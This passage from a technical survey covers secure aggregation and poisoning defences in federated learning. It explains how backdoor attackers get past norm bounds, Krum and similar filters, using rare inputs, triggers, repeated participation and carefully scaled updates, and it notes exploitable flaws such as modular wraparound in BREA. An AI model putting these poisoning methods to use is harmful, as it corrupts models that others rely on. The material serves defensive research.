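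A round of training needs three rounds of communication:

1. Every client sends its encrypted update, an encrypted share of its key for each committee member, and proofs that the update is within the norm bounds, the encryption is correct and the shares fit its key.
2. The server drops clients whose proofs fail and forwards the other clients' shares to the committee. Members report any share that doesn't match its commitment.
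3. The server announces the final list of clients. Each member adds up the shares from those clients and returns one number.

The second step is necessary because a malicious client could send a good share to one member and a bad one to another. If only the first member included that client in its sum, their answers would lie on different curves and the server couldn't combine them. Members must therefore agree on whom to include, but a malicious member might falsely accuse an honest client. Armadillo has each accuser reveal the disputed share with a proof that it decrypted the share correctly. The server can then check the share against the client's commitment and ignore false complaints.

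A malicious client could also exploit complaints by copying an honest client's encrypted shares, submitting them as its own, and waiting for the committee to reveal them. To prevent this, every encrypted share carries a label with the training round, the sender and the recipient. A copied share has the wrong label, so a committee member can reject it without decrypting it.

### What Armadillo costs

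For updates with about 16,000 coordinates (2¹⁴), a client needs about 15 seconds on one thread of an Apple M4 processor and uploads 660 kilobytes. For about 1,000 coordinates, it needs 1.1 seconds and uploads 166 kilobytes. At the larger size, proving that the encryption errors are small takes 6.2 of the 15 seconds, slightly longer than proving the limit on the update's own coordinates. Committee members do much less work, each taking 0.08 seconds to check and decrypt the shares of 1,000 clients.

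The upload is large for such a small update because each encrypted coordinate takes 32 bytes. At 262,144 coordinates, the encrypted update alone would take 8.4 megabytes, about eight times ACORN-detect's whole upload. Ma and colleagues say they designed Armadillo for small models, such as those on phones, and their security parameters cover updates of up to 2¹⁴ coordinates. Their settings also limit each coordinate to whole numbers from −6 to 6, so that totals over 5,000 clients fit into 16 bits. ACORN-detect's tests used 16-bit coordinates. Whether a model trains well with updates as coarse as Armadillo's probably depends on the task.

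Committee members keep their decryption keys for many rounds. An attacker who later breaks into enough of their devices could decrypt old shares that the server has stored, so members need to replace their keys regularly and erase the old ones. Erasing keys wouldn't protect the shares from a future quantum computer, because the shares are encrypted using discrete logarithms, while the encryption of the updates relies on a lattice problem. Someone who recorded the shares could eventually use such a computer to decrypt them, rebuild a client's key and read its update.

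### More rounds lose more clients

Armadillo uses slower proofs than ACORN-robust but needs fewer rounds. This reduces dropouts, because the server waits for a fixed time in each round and treats any client that hasn't answered as a dropout. If 1 per cent of clients are late in each round, a protocol with 20 rounds may lose 20 per cent of them, and it fails if it can tolerate losing only 15 per cent.

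The server can wait longer so that fewer clients are late, but it must then wait longer in every round. Ma and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients and a protocol that could lose 10 per cent of them in total, and they divided this allowance equally among the rounds.

| Protocol | Rounds | Late clients allowed per round | Wait per round | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armadillo | 3 | 3.3% | 12 s | 36 s |
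| ACORN-robust, 1% malicious | 9 | 1.1% | 22.5 s | 203 s |
| ACORN-robust, 10% malicious | 13 | 0.8% | 25.5 s | 332 s |

Including computation, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds, and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds. Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues estimated its clients' computing time by counting operations and left out its server's time. The waiting times come from a model of network delays. A faster network would shorten the waits for both protocols, but ACORN-robust would still need at least three times as many rounds.

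### Why a malicious server is harder

ACORN-robust and Armadillo guarantee privacy only against a semi-honest server, partly because of how they remove clients. In ACORN-robust, the server learns the masks of any client it removes, so a malicious server could accuse an honest client and read its update. The protocol could require the server to attach evidence to each accusation, but this would increase communication. In Armadillo, a malicious server could forward an honest client's encrypted shares with the wrong commitments. Members would complain and reveal the shares, and with enough shares the server could rebuild the client's key.

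RoFL and ACORN-detect don't remove clients in this way, and they claim privacy against a malicious server. Ma and colleagues found a gap in the usual proof of this claim. The gap arises because a malicious server decides which clients count as dropouts after seeing the masked updates, so the simulator that imitates the honest clients has to send masked numbers before it knows what total they should produce.

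Suppose the simulator has already sent 271 for client A when it turns out that A's value must be 2 to make the total correct. A's mask must then be 269. In plain secure aggregation, A's mask comes from expanding a secret seed, and the security proof treats this expansion as a table of random numbers that the simulator can fill in late, so it can enter 269. With a validity check, A must also commit to its mask at the start and prove that 271 is the sum of this mask and a valid update. Entering 269 afterwards would contradict the commitment.

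Ma and colleagues allow one exception, a commitment with a trapdoor that lets the simulator change the committed value. In the toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23, with g = 2 and h = 3, the commitment g² · h⁴ equals 2. Someone who knows that h = g⁸ can work out that g³ · h⁸ also equals 2, and so can claim that the hidden value was 3 instead of 2. In a real group nobody knows this exponent, but a hypothetical simulator could pick the exponent first and compute h from it. ACORN-detect's Pedersen commitments allow this, so its proof may be repairable. RoFL's proof seems harder to repair, because each commitment also contains g^r, which fixes the mask.

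Ma and colleagues point out that secret-sharing the whole update would also avoid the problem, because there would be no seed to expand. EIFFeL does this, and its privacy proof covers a malicious server, although Feldman's commitments would still expose coordinates that are easy to guess. The other designs share only short keys or seeds because sharing whole updates takes more traffic.

A malicious server can also attack before aggregation starts, by sending particular clients models crafted so that the total reveals their data. Bell and colleagues exclude this attack from their proofs and suggest that clients compare hashes of the models they receive. Armadillo's committee could instead take a majority vote on the hashes and leave out clients whose model differs.

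### Removal without a server

*zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) works without a server. The participants jointly create a public key, and each holds only a share of the matching private key. Each participant encrypts its input, broadcasts it with a validity proof, and checks everyone else's proofs. The participants exclude the inputs that fail, add up the rest and decrypt only the total. Decryption requires a set minimum number of participants. Nobody needs to file complaints, because everyone can run the same public test, but the network must eventually deliver the same messages to every honest participant.

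This design has to prevent a substitution attack, in which a participant proves that 34 lies between 0 and 255 but attaches an encryption of 100,000. In the Bulletproofs version, Ramanan and colleagues derive part of the proof's randomness from the encrypted number, so the proof can't be used with a different encrypted number.

The tests used 5 to 500 participants, each holding a single small integer. With 100 participants, the protocol added about 0.15 seconds per round. An encrypted integer and its proofs take 924 bytes, so an update with 16,384 coordinates would take about 15 megabytes if each coordinate needed its own proof. Each participant in a group of 100 would then download about 1.5 gigabytes per round, which makes the protocol more suitable for votes or meter readings than for training models.

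## Experiments on how much poisoning a norm bound stops

RoFL, ACORN, RiseFL, PINE, EIFFeL and Armadillo check the norms of updates, so how well they protect a model from poisoning depends on how much damage an attacker can do with updates short enough to pass.

### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose m of the n clients in a round are malicious and the L2 bound is B. If an attacker replaces one valid update with another, the two are at most 2B apart, which happens when they have full length and point in opposite directions. With m attackers, and after the server divides by n, the average therefore moves by at most

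2mB / n

One attacker among 30 clients with a norm bound of 3 can move the average by at most 0.2. Half of that comes from the malicious update and half from the honest update it replaced.

This rules out replacing the model in one round, unless the model the attacker wants is already very close to the current one. In the earlier example with ten clients, the attacker sent 2.0 to move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.70. With a bound of 0.3, the attacker can add only 0.03 per round, so it needs at least seven rounds, and more if the honest clients move the parameter back in the meantime.

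The formula also measures how far the parameters move, not how the model's behaviour changes. A small change to the parameters can reverse a few of a model's answers while leaving most unchanged, and only experiments can show how small a change can do this.

### Early results pointed both ways

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping with some added noise on their word predictor. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. Clipping limits low enough to stop the backdoor also badly damaged the model's ordinary predictions.

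Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and the attacker tried to make the model classify certain writers' sevens as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the same sevens. With one attacker in every round, a norm bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, because about 90 per cent of honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds. A bound of 5 did not stop it. The attack was weaker when fewer than 1 per cent of clients were malicious, but Sun and colleagues warned that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better.

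In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) aimed backdoors at inputs that rarely occur in the training data. They suggested that an attacker could get past a defence by inserting such a backdoor gradually over several rounds. When honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the same inputs, their training tended to erase the backdoor. Krum sometimes helped the attacker, because it discarded honest updates and accepted the malicious one.

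The evidence on untargeted attacks was more consistent. According to Lycklama and colleagues, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) showed that norm bounds are highly effective against these attacks in realistic deployments. Lycklama and colleagues designed the RoFL experiments to find out why the results on backdoors disagreed.

### Common and rare inputs

Lycklama and colleagues suspected that the amount of poisoning a norm bound stops depends on which inputs the attacker chooses, so they compared backdoors on common inputs with backdoors on rare ones in two tasks.

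| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Federated-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| Clients enrolled | 3,383 | 100 |
| Clients per round | 30 | 40 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 88% | 80% |
| Backdoor on common inputs | Sevens by 30 writers read as ones | Green cars labelled as birds |
| Backdoor on rare inputs | European-style sevens, with a crossbar, read as ones | Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks |

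The attacker knew the bound and used three methods designed to work within it. One kept the update's norm small throughout training, another targeted parameters that honest clients seldom change, and the third simulated how later rounds would affect the backdoor.

Without a bound, a single client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. L2 bounds of 4 and 5 stopped all three methods. One-round backdoors on rare inputs also failed under a bound. Without a bound, they lasted much longer than backdoors on common inputs, which almost disappeared within a few rounds. The rare-digit backdoor was still present after 200 rounds.

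Lycklama and colleagues then put one attacker in every round. With no bound, backdoors on common inputs worked more than 95 per cent of the time for digits and more than 80 per cent for photographs. With a bound of 1.5 times the median norm, their success rate stayed below 10 per cent throughout training. Under the same bound, backdoors on rare inputs reached a 50 per cent success rate after 75 rounds for digits and after 500 for photographs.

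The attacker needed little influence for this. In the digit task, the server divided each update by 30, so 75 rounds gave the attacker the weight of at most two and a half full-length updates. In the photograph task, the server divided by all 100 enrolled clients, so 500 rounds gave the attacker the weight of five. These small contributions could accumulate because few honest clients had crossed sevens or Southwest planes in their data, so honest training did little to correct the model.

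Images of pure random noise are rarer still, and the model memorised the attacker's labels for them almost perfectly in under 100 rounds. An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. Under the same bound, adding a trigger to the common inputs raised backdoor accuracy by more than 85 per cent for the digits and 25 per cent for the photographs.

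Lycklama and colleagues conclude that no norm bound can prevent a persistent attack of this kind without also preventing the model from learning unusual but genuine examples. An attacker may not need to craft its updates. With rare inputs, clients that trained normally on mislabelled pictures came within 50 per cent of the success of clients that crafted their updates, and with random noise the two groups did about equally well.

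EIFFeL's good results against backdoors also came from tests on images of sevens and green cars. These inputs are common, so the results don't show that a norm bound would stop a backdoor on rare ones.

### Choosing the bound

A norm bound that is too tight slows training because honest clients must clip their updates heavily, but a looser bound lets an attacker scale up its update more. RoFL's experiments with one attacker in every round show how wide the range is between too tight and too loose.

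| L2 bound | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Slows training unnecessarily | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stops the common backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy | 1 | 5 |
| Lets the common backdoor through | 10 | 30 |
| 1.5 times the median norm, over the course of training | 0.24 to 0.86 | 1.96 to 2.81 |

These numbers don't carry over to other systems. Sun and colleagues needed a bound of 3 for a very similar digit task, probably in part because their clients used a learning rate ten times as high, which produced larger updates. Updates also tend to shrink as the model improves, so a fixed bound that suits the early rounds may be too loose later.

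A bound set at a multiple of the median norm adjusts automatically to the lengths of the updates. The server doesn't have to verify the lengths that clients report, because a minority of malicious clients can't move the median very far. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and report enormous lengths, the median is about the 50th shortest of the 80 honest updates instead of the 40th. The bound rises a little, but it still depends on the length of an honest update.

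The multiplier still needs tuning. A multiplier of 1.5 stopped the common backdoors without slowing training, but at 15 they had considerable success. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by less than 6 per cent at multipliers below 15 and only began to work at around 30. Limits on the largest coordinate also worked, at 0.01 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs, which is useful because RoFL can check these limits by sampling.

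A tight bound hurts clients with unusual data the most. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a two-server system that trains a network intrusion detector for ten simulated oilfield sites. The servers compute a reference update on a small clean dataset and reject any update longer than a chosen multiple of the reference's length. They also reject updates whose direction differs too much from the reference's, and the figures below reflect both tests.

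| Bound, as a multiple of the reference length | Honest updates rejected | Accepted from the most typical third of sites | Accepted from the least typical third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 5.0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The sites that a tight bound excludes may be the only ones that have seen a particular kind of intrusion. Rejecting their updates also helps the attacker, because the n in 2mB/n counts only the updates that enter the total. If two of ten sites are malicious and the servers reject 43.5 per cent of the honest updates, the attackers' share of the accepted updates rises from 20 per cent to about 31 per cent. RoFL avoids this by having honest clients clip their updates before sending them, so clients with long updates lose some influence but stay in the total.

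### When attackers make up a large share

RoFL's bound of 1.5 times the median still worked with a second attacker in each round. With more attackers, it gradually failed even for common inputs. In the digit task, backdoor success was close to zero when up to 6.6 per cent of the clients in a round were malicious and above 50 per cent when 26.7 per cent were. In the photograph task, backdoor success was low when up to 5 per cent of clients were malicious and passed 50 per cent when half were.

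Crafting updates also gave attackers less of an advantage as their number grew. Clients that only trained on mislabelled data achieved at least 60 per cent of the backdoor accuracy of clients that crafted their updates. A norm bound removes much of what an attacker gains by breaking the training procedure, but an attacker can still benefit from controlling many clients.

Large groups of attackers can defeat a norm bound with untargeted attacks too. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a norm bound alone, set at 3.5 times the reference length. They scored the detector by its F1, an accuracy measure averaged over 15 types of traffic, where 1 is perfect.

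| Attack | Share of malicious sites | F1 with no defence | F1 with a norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Update reversed and multiplied by 4 | 20% | 0.091 | 0.691 |
| Harmful update just within the bound | 20% | 0.393 | 0.398 |
| Harmful update just within the bound | 30% | 0.046 | 0.039 |

The bound worked very well against an attacker who ignored it but gave no useful protection against one who knew it, because the second attacker could keep its updates short enough to pass. A typical honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference. The first attacker's reversed update was nearly five times as long as the reference, which was too long to pass, while the careful attacker's was 3.3 times as long. Three of these careful updates have a combined length of about 10 times the reference, compared with about 8.5 for seven typical honest updates, even if the honest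 ones all point the same way. When attackers made up 30 per cent of the sites, they therefore outweighed the honest sites while staying within the bound.

A tighter bound would have reduced that advantage. In the full system, which also checks direction, F1 against the 30 per cent attacker rose from 0.571 to 0.641 when the servers clipped accepted updates to the length of the reference. In a run without attackers, clipping lowered F1 by 0.011.

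Neither result contradicts the earlier optimism about untargeted attacks, which concerned much smaller shares of malicious clients. Lycklama and colleagues assumed that fewer than 5 per cent of the clients in a round are malicious, a figure they took from Shejwalkar and colleagues. In *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), a fifth of the clients were malicious. Although these clients didn't communicate with one another, they reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by 80 percentage points against Clipped Clustering, a defence that clips updates and then groups them by similarity. Mouri and colleagues didn't test a norm bound on its own, but clipping was not enough to make that defence work.

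### A single attacker in Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about norm bounds than Lycklama and colleagues. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Their attacker knew the defence and all its settings, and saw every honest update before sending its own. They designed a separate attack for each defence and looked for the smallest number of malicious clients needed to break that defence. They appear to count a defence as broken once the backdoor works at least half the time.

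Besides Krum and a norm bound, the experiments included three defences that need to see individual updates. Median-of-means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages. FLAME discards updates that point in unusual directions, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. Multi-Metrics ranks updates by three measures of how far they are from the others and keeps the best 30 per cent.

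| Defence | Malicious clients needed, out of 20 | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Backdoor success with 8 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.62% | 83.02% | 99.99% |
| Norm bound | 1 | 90.49% | 87.93% | 99.97% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.34% | 78.85% | 99.98% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.81% | 83.49% | 99.99% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61% | 82.16% | 98.25% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.86% | 76.16% | 99.30% |

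Fenaux and colleagues report that one malicious client defeated every norm bound that left the model usable. Krum did no better with full access to the updates, so secure aggregation did not cause the poor result.

Several differences between the experiments help explain why RoFL's bound looked so much better, and the most important is probably the type of backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues seem to have used an artificial trigger, whereas RoFL's best results were for backdoors on ordinary images of sevens and green cars. When Lycklama and colleagues added an artificial trigger, RoFL's bound failed too.

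The attacker also had more weight. One client out of 20 supplies 5 per cent of the average, compared with 1 per cent in RoFL's photograph task, where the server divided the sum of the updates by 100. In both studies the attacker took part in every round, so it could renew the backdoor before honest training wore it away.

The attacker's knowledge of the honest updates probably matters less here than it seems to. An attacker needs that knowledge against Krum to calculate how close to the honest updates it must stay. Against a norm bound, the attacker trains a malicious update and scales it to the permitted length, which requires knowing only the bound. Honest clients also need to know the bound, so an ordinary malicious client could presumably carry out the same attack.

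### Repairing the summed model

Fenaux and colleagues argue that defences fail because each handles only one kind of attack. Filters and bounds work against updates that differ greatly from the honest ones. Repairing the finished model works against backdoors that differ only slightly from honest training, because a little retraining removes them. An attacker facing one of these defences can choose an update size that it handles badly. If the server uses both, the attacker needs an update small enough to pass the filter but large enough to survive the repair, and there may be no such update.

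To repair the model, the server retrains it on a small set of clean examples and limits the size of each training step so that retraining doesn't ruin it. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 pictures, which was 4 per cent of the training data and fewer than the average client held. Repair alone failed against one malicious client, whose backdoor succeeded 87 per cent of the time, but combining repair with other defences worked better.

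| Defence combined with repair | Malicious clients needed, out of 20 | Without repair | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | 4 | 1 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |
| Krum | more than 8 | 1 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| FLAME | more than 8 | 2 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Multi-Metrics | more than 8 | 4 | 35.51% | 79.56% |

Fenaux and colleagues call the last three combinations undefeated, but the backdoor still worked on about a third of the triggered pictures when the defense was Multi-Metrics with repair.

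The repair works under secure aggregation because it needs only the summed model and some clean data. The other half of the remedy works there only if it is a norm bound. A server that sees only sums can therefore use the first combination in the table, which raises the number of malicious clients needed for a successful attack from one to four. It cannot use the three combinations that withstood eight malicious clients.

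Clean data may also be hard to get. Fenaux and colleagues suggest getting it from public data, volunteers or one trusted client. For a phone keyboard, public text may differ from what people type, and repairing the model with it could then remove some of what the model learned from honest clients along with the backdoor.

### How often attackers take part

In a large deployment, the server picks a small random sample of the enrolled devices each round, so no client can count on being in every round. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested norm clipping under these conditions. A tenth of all clients were malicious, and over 300 rounds they attacked whenever the server selected them. In separate runs, the attackers took part in only one round and scaled up their updates. The table gives the backdoor's average success, which for the 300-round attacks is taken over the last 30 rounds.

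| Attack | Photographs, no defence | Photographs, clipping | Handwriting, no defence | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, one round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed pattern, many rounds | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Pattern split among attackers | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
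| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping eliminated the one-round attack but made little difference to most of the longer ones. It did make the fixed-pattern backdoor in the photographs fade sooner. After the attack ended, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50 per cent for 127 rounds with clipping and 263 without. Aljumaily and colleagues also found that a plain backdoor in their intrusion detector passed the norm bound and worked every time. Such updates come from fairly normal training on partly mislabelled data, so their norms aren't unusually large and clipping barely changes them.

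A tenth of all clients would be an enormous number of phones. If a share p of devices is compromised and the server picks n at random, the probability that a round includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sun and colleagues describe a realistic phone deployment as ten million or more devices, of which the server selects 100 to 1,000 per round.

| Share compromised | Devices, out of 10 million | Rounds with an attacker, 100 clients each | Rounds with an attacker, 1,000 clients each |
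|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

An attacker who has compromised 0.1 per cent of the devices is therefore present in 63 per cent of rounds with 1,000 clients. Without a norm bound, the attacker can replace the model in any one of those rounds, and will rarely wait more than a few rounds for the chance.

Under a norm bound, how often attackers are selected matters much less than how large a share of each round they make up. The attackers in Dao and colleagues' photograph task were present in about 67 per cent of rounds, almost the same proportion as above, but the server picked only ten clients at a time, so each attacker made up a tenth of the round instead of a thousandth. On average, compromised clients can contribute at most p · B per round, however many clients the server selects. With 0.1 per cent of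 clients compromised, this is a thousandth of a full-length update, compared with a thirtieth in RoFL's digit task and a twentieth in *Hammer and Anvil*. At that rate, the two and a half full-length updates that planted the rare-digit backdoor would take about 2,500 rounds to accumulate. It is unclear whether the early contributions would survive that many rounds of training by honest clients.

Newer experiments also suggest that the number of malicious updates matters most. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) re-examined the claim that backdoors become stronger when several clients each train on one piece of the trigger. They found that earlier researchers had compared several attackers with one, and so had not separated the effect of splitting from the effect of extra attackers. Adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised backdoor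 success by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In one set-up, a single attacker that took part four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers. They also note that most studies report how many clients are malicious but not how many of those take part, which makes the results hard to apply to real deployments.

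Lycklama and colleagues think a persistent attack on a large deployment would require more than 1 per cent of its clients, possibly hundreds of thousands of devices, and regard this as unlikely. Mouri and colleagues are less reassured, noting that malware could infect many phones without the attacker having to coordinate them afterwards, and that other researchers have proposed using fake clients running on virtual machines. A norm bound applies equally to fake and real clients, so its value on phones also depends on how well the operator controls who can enrol.

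In a group of 20 hospitals, by contrast, all of them usually take part in every round. Mouri and colleagues expect such organisations to be much harder to break into than phones. But an attacker who does get into one hospital has about the same weight and persistence as the single client that defeated the norm bound in *Hammer and Anvil*.

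## Running Krum and medians on secret-shared updates in BREA and its successors

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics withstood eight malicious clients when combined with model repair. All three rules compare clients' updates with one another. A server that sees only the sum of the updates can't make these comparisons, but parties that hold secret shares of the updates can make them together. In principle, they can compute any aggregation rule this way, but doing so can take an enormous amount of computation and communication.

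### Additions, multiplications and comparisons

Parties can add secret-shared numbers without communicating, but Krum uses squared distances between updates, which take one multiplication per coordinate for each pair of clients. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, so for a model with a million parameters, Krum takes about 5 billion multiplications per round.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured a computation of about this size in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*. Two servers ran multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, for 32 clients and a model with 11 million parameters, which makes 496 pairs and 5.5 billion multiplications. The run took just over four hours, and the servers exchanged 16 terabytes of data, or about 3 kilobytes per multiplication. Nearly all of this traffic came from preparing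 the random numbers that Beaver's technique consumes.

A median needs comparisons, which are harder still. The shares of two numbers don't show which number is larger, so the parties usually have to convert them into shared binary digits and work through those. They must also make the same sequence of comparisons whatever the numbers are, or the sequence would reveal information about them. One standard sequence for sorting 128 numbers has 1,471 comparisons. Finding a separate median for each of a million parameters could therefore take more than a billion comparisons, each made up of many smaller steps.

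*SABLE* (Choffrut, Sirdey and Guerraoui, 2023) presents an efficient way to compute a trimmed mean using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. In *PriRoAgg*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) put the computation required by homomorphic encryption at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of ordinary federated learning, and note that some systems based on it handle only simple models.

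### BREA, step by step

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) introduced BREA, which runs multi-Krum with a single server. As in EIFFeL, the clients hold shares of one another's updates.

1. Each client scales up its update and rounds it to whole numbers at random, so that 3.7 becomes 4 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. The rounding errors then average out.
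2. It splits every coordinate among all the clients with Shamir's secret sharing and publishes commitments that recipients use to test their shares.
3. For every pair of clients, each client calculates the squared distance between the two shares it holds and sends the result to the server.
4. The server reconstructs the true distances from these results and corrects wrong answers.
5. The server gives each client a score, the sum of the distances to its nearest neighbours. It selects the client with the lowest score and repeats this among the remaining clients until it has m of them.
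6. The server announces the list. Each client adds up its shares of the selected updates, and the server reconstructs their total.

Step 3 works because clients can square shares without communicating with one another. Suppose A hides 2 in the line 2 + 3x, and B hides 5 in the line 5 + x.

| Holder | Share of A's number | Share of B's number | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
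| x = 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 11 | 8 | 9 |

The squared differences lie on the curve 9 − 12x + 4x², whose value at x = 0 is 9, the square of 2 − 5. Determining this curve takes three points, one more than a line. In general, if T colluding clients must learn nothing from their shares, the server needs 2T + 1 correct answers to recover a distance.

As in EIFFeL, a wrong answer counts twice and a missing one once. Multi-Krum also has a requirement of its own, because honest clients must sufficiently outnumber malicious ones. With N clients, of whom A are malicious and D drop out, BREA therefore needs

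N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

Malicious clients may pool their shares, so BREA's privacy threshold T, the number of colluding clients it can withstand without leaking updates, should be at least A, the number of malicious clients. BREA can then tolerate at most 24 attackers in a group of 100, even if nobody drops out, while EIFFeL can tolerate 32.

BREA avoids the servers' terabytes of traffic, but every client has to do the whole calculation. In the example with 100 clients and a million parameters, each client performs all 5 billion multiplications. It also sends 99 shares, each as long as its update, which total about 400 megabytes with 32-bit numbers. The server receives 4,950 distances from each of the 100 clients, or only 2 megabytes in total. However, this traffic grows with the cube of the group size and would reach 2 gigabytes for 1,000 clients. A variant of BREA packs many distances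 onto one curve, which reduces the growth to the square of the group size.

In a test with 40 clients training on handwritten digits, 12 malicious clients barely affected BREA's accuracy, while ordinary averaging failed to converge. The results were similar for a model with a million parameters and for 100 clients who each had examples of only two digits. But the attackers sent random vectors, which are among the easiest poisoned updates to detect. By the formula above, the settings for 40 clients also allow only one client to drop out.

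BREA's commitments have the same weakness as EIFFeL's, made worse by the small prime that So and colleagues used in their test. The prime was about 4.3 billion, and the exponents in the commitments come from the same range. A standard algorithm can find an exponent that small in roughly 100,000 steps, so anyone could recover the updates from the public commitments. A real system would need a much larger prime and a random mask in each commitment, as in RoFL.

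Wraparound is also a problem. So and colleagues assume that the prime modulus is large enough for distances not to wrap around, but nothing in the protocol seems to stop an attacker from sending an update that makes them wrap. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and two honest clients have the updates (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0). If an attacker sends (2, 10, 1), its squared distances from them are 101 and 102, which become 0 and 1 modulo 101. The update would therefore appear very close to both honest ones, and Multi-Krum would select it.

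With the prime used in the test, an attacker could hide a change of length 64 in four coordinates that honest clients leave at zero, such as the entries for rare words in a word predictor. The server might notice such large entries in the total, but PINE's test for wraparound would be more reliable.

### Two servers and one upload

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) moves this work from the clients to two servers. Each client uploads one share to each server, and the servers calculate the distances with Beaver's technique. Only server 2 learns the distances. It runs Krum, or any other distance-based rule, and gives each client a weight, such as 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. It then splits the weights into shares, the servers multiply them by the shared updates, and server 1 reconstructs the total.

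He and colleagues tested the protocol with five clients and 1.2 million parameters and found only moderate overhead. But five clients form only ten pairs, so the four-hour run with 32 clients better indicates the overhead for larger groups.

They also suggest that clients could share real numbers without rounding them, but each share would then leak a little about the update, as Aion's small masks do.

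### Distances between compressed updates

The parties can avoid most of the multiplications by compressing the updates into random sums, much as RiseFL does to estimate lengths. Suppose two updates differ by (3, 4). Adding the entries with random signs gives 7, −1, 1 or −7. The squares of these sums average 25, which is the squared distance. A few thousand such sums are enough for a good estimate, even if the updates have millions of entries.

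Zhang and colleagues' ABBR system does this with two servers. Both generate the same random signs and apply them to their own shares, which takes only additions and subtractions. The number of sums depends on the number of clients and the desired precision, not on the size of the model. For estimates that are usually within 10 per cent of the squared distance, ABBR uses 2,332 sums for 32 clients and 3,240 for 128. Computing the distances for 32 clients then takes 1.2 million multiplications instead of 5.5 billion.

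The table shows the servers' total time and traffic for multi-Krum, including preparation.

| Clients | Parameters | Time, full updates | Time, ABBR | Traffic, full updates | Traffic, ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 266,000 | 479 s | 20 s | 382 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 128 | 266,000 | 7,889 s | 321 s | 6,259 GB | 86 GB |
| 32 | 11 million | 14,845 s | 132 s | 16,141 GB | 3.7 GB |
| 128 | 11 million | over 30,000 s | 876 s | not finished | 86 GB |

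The number of distances depends only on the number of clients, so it is also practical for the servers to compare the distances while keeping them hidden. Neither server sees them, whereas BREA and the protocol of He and colleagues reveal them to a server. The servers then add up the full-length updates of the clients that the rule accepts.

Without attackers, compression lowered most models' accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points. The largest loss was 2.5 points, for FLAME on CIFAR-10, and it fell to 1 point when ABBR used about twice as many sums. This compression doesn't work for medians, because each sum mixes all the parameters together.

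An estimated distance can occasionally let a malicious update through, so ABBR also shortens any accepted update longer than the median length to the length of the shortest update in the round. This looks like a mistake, because a malicious client could send an update of almost zero length, and every accepted update longer than the median would then shrink to almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks by clients who knew the defence, but both were designed to push the model as far as possible in a harmful direction, not to shrink honest updates. Shortening long updates to the median length instead would avoid the problem.

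### Clients that calculate their own weights

Like two of EIFFeL's checks, some robust rules compare each client's update with a public reference update instead of with other clients' updates. FLTrust weights each client by the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or by 0 if the cosine is negative. It also rescales every update to the length of the reference.

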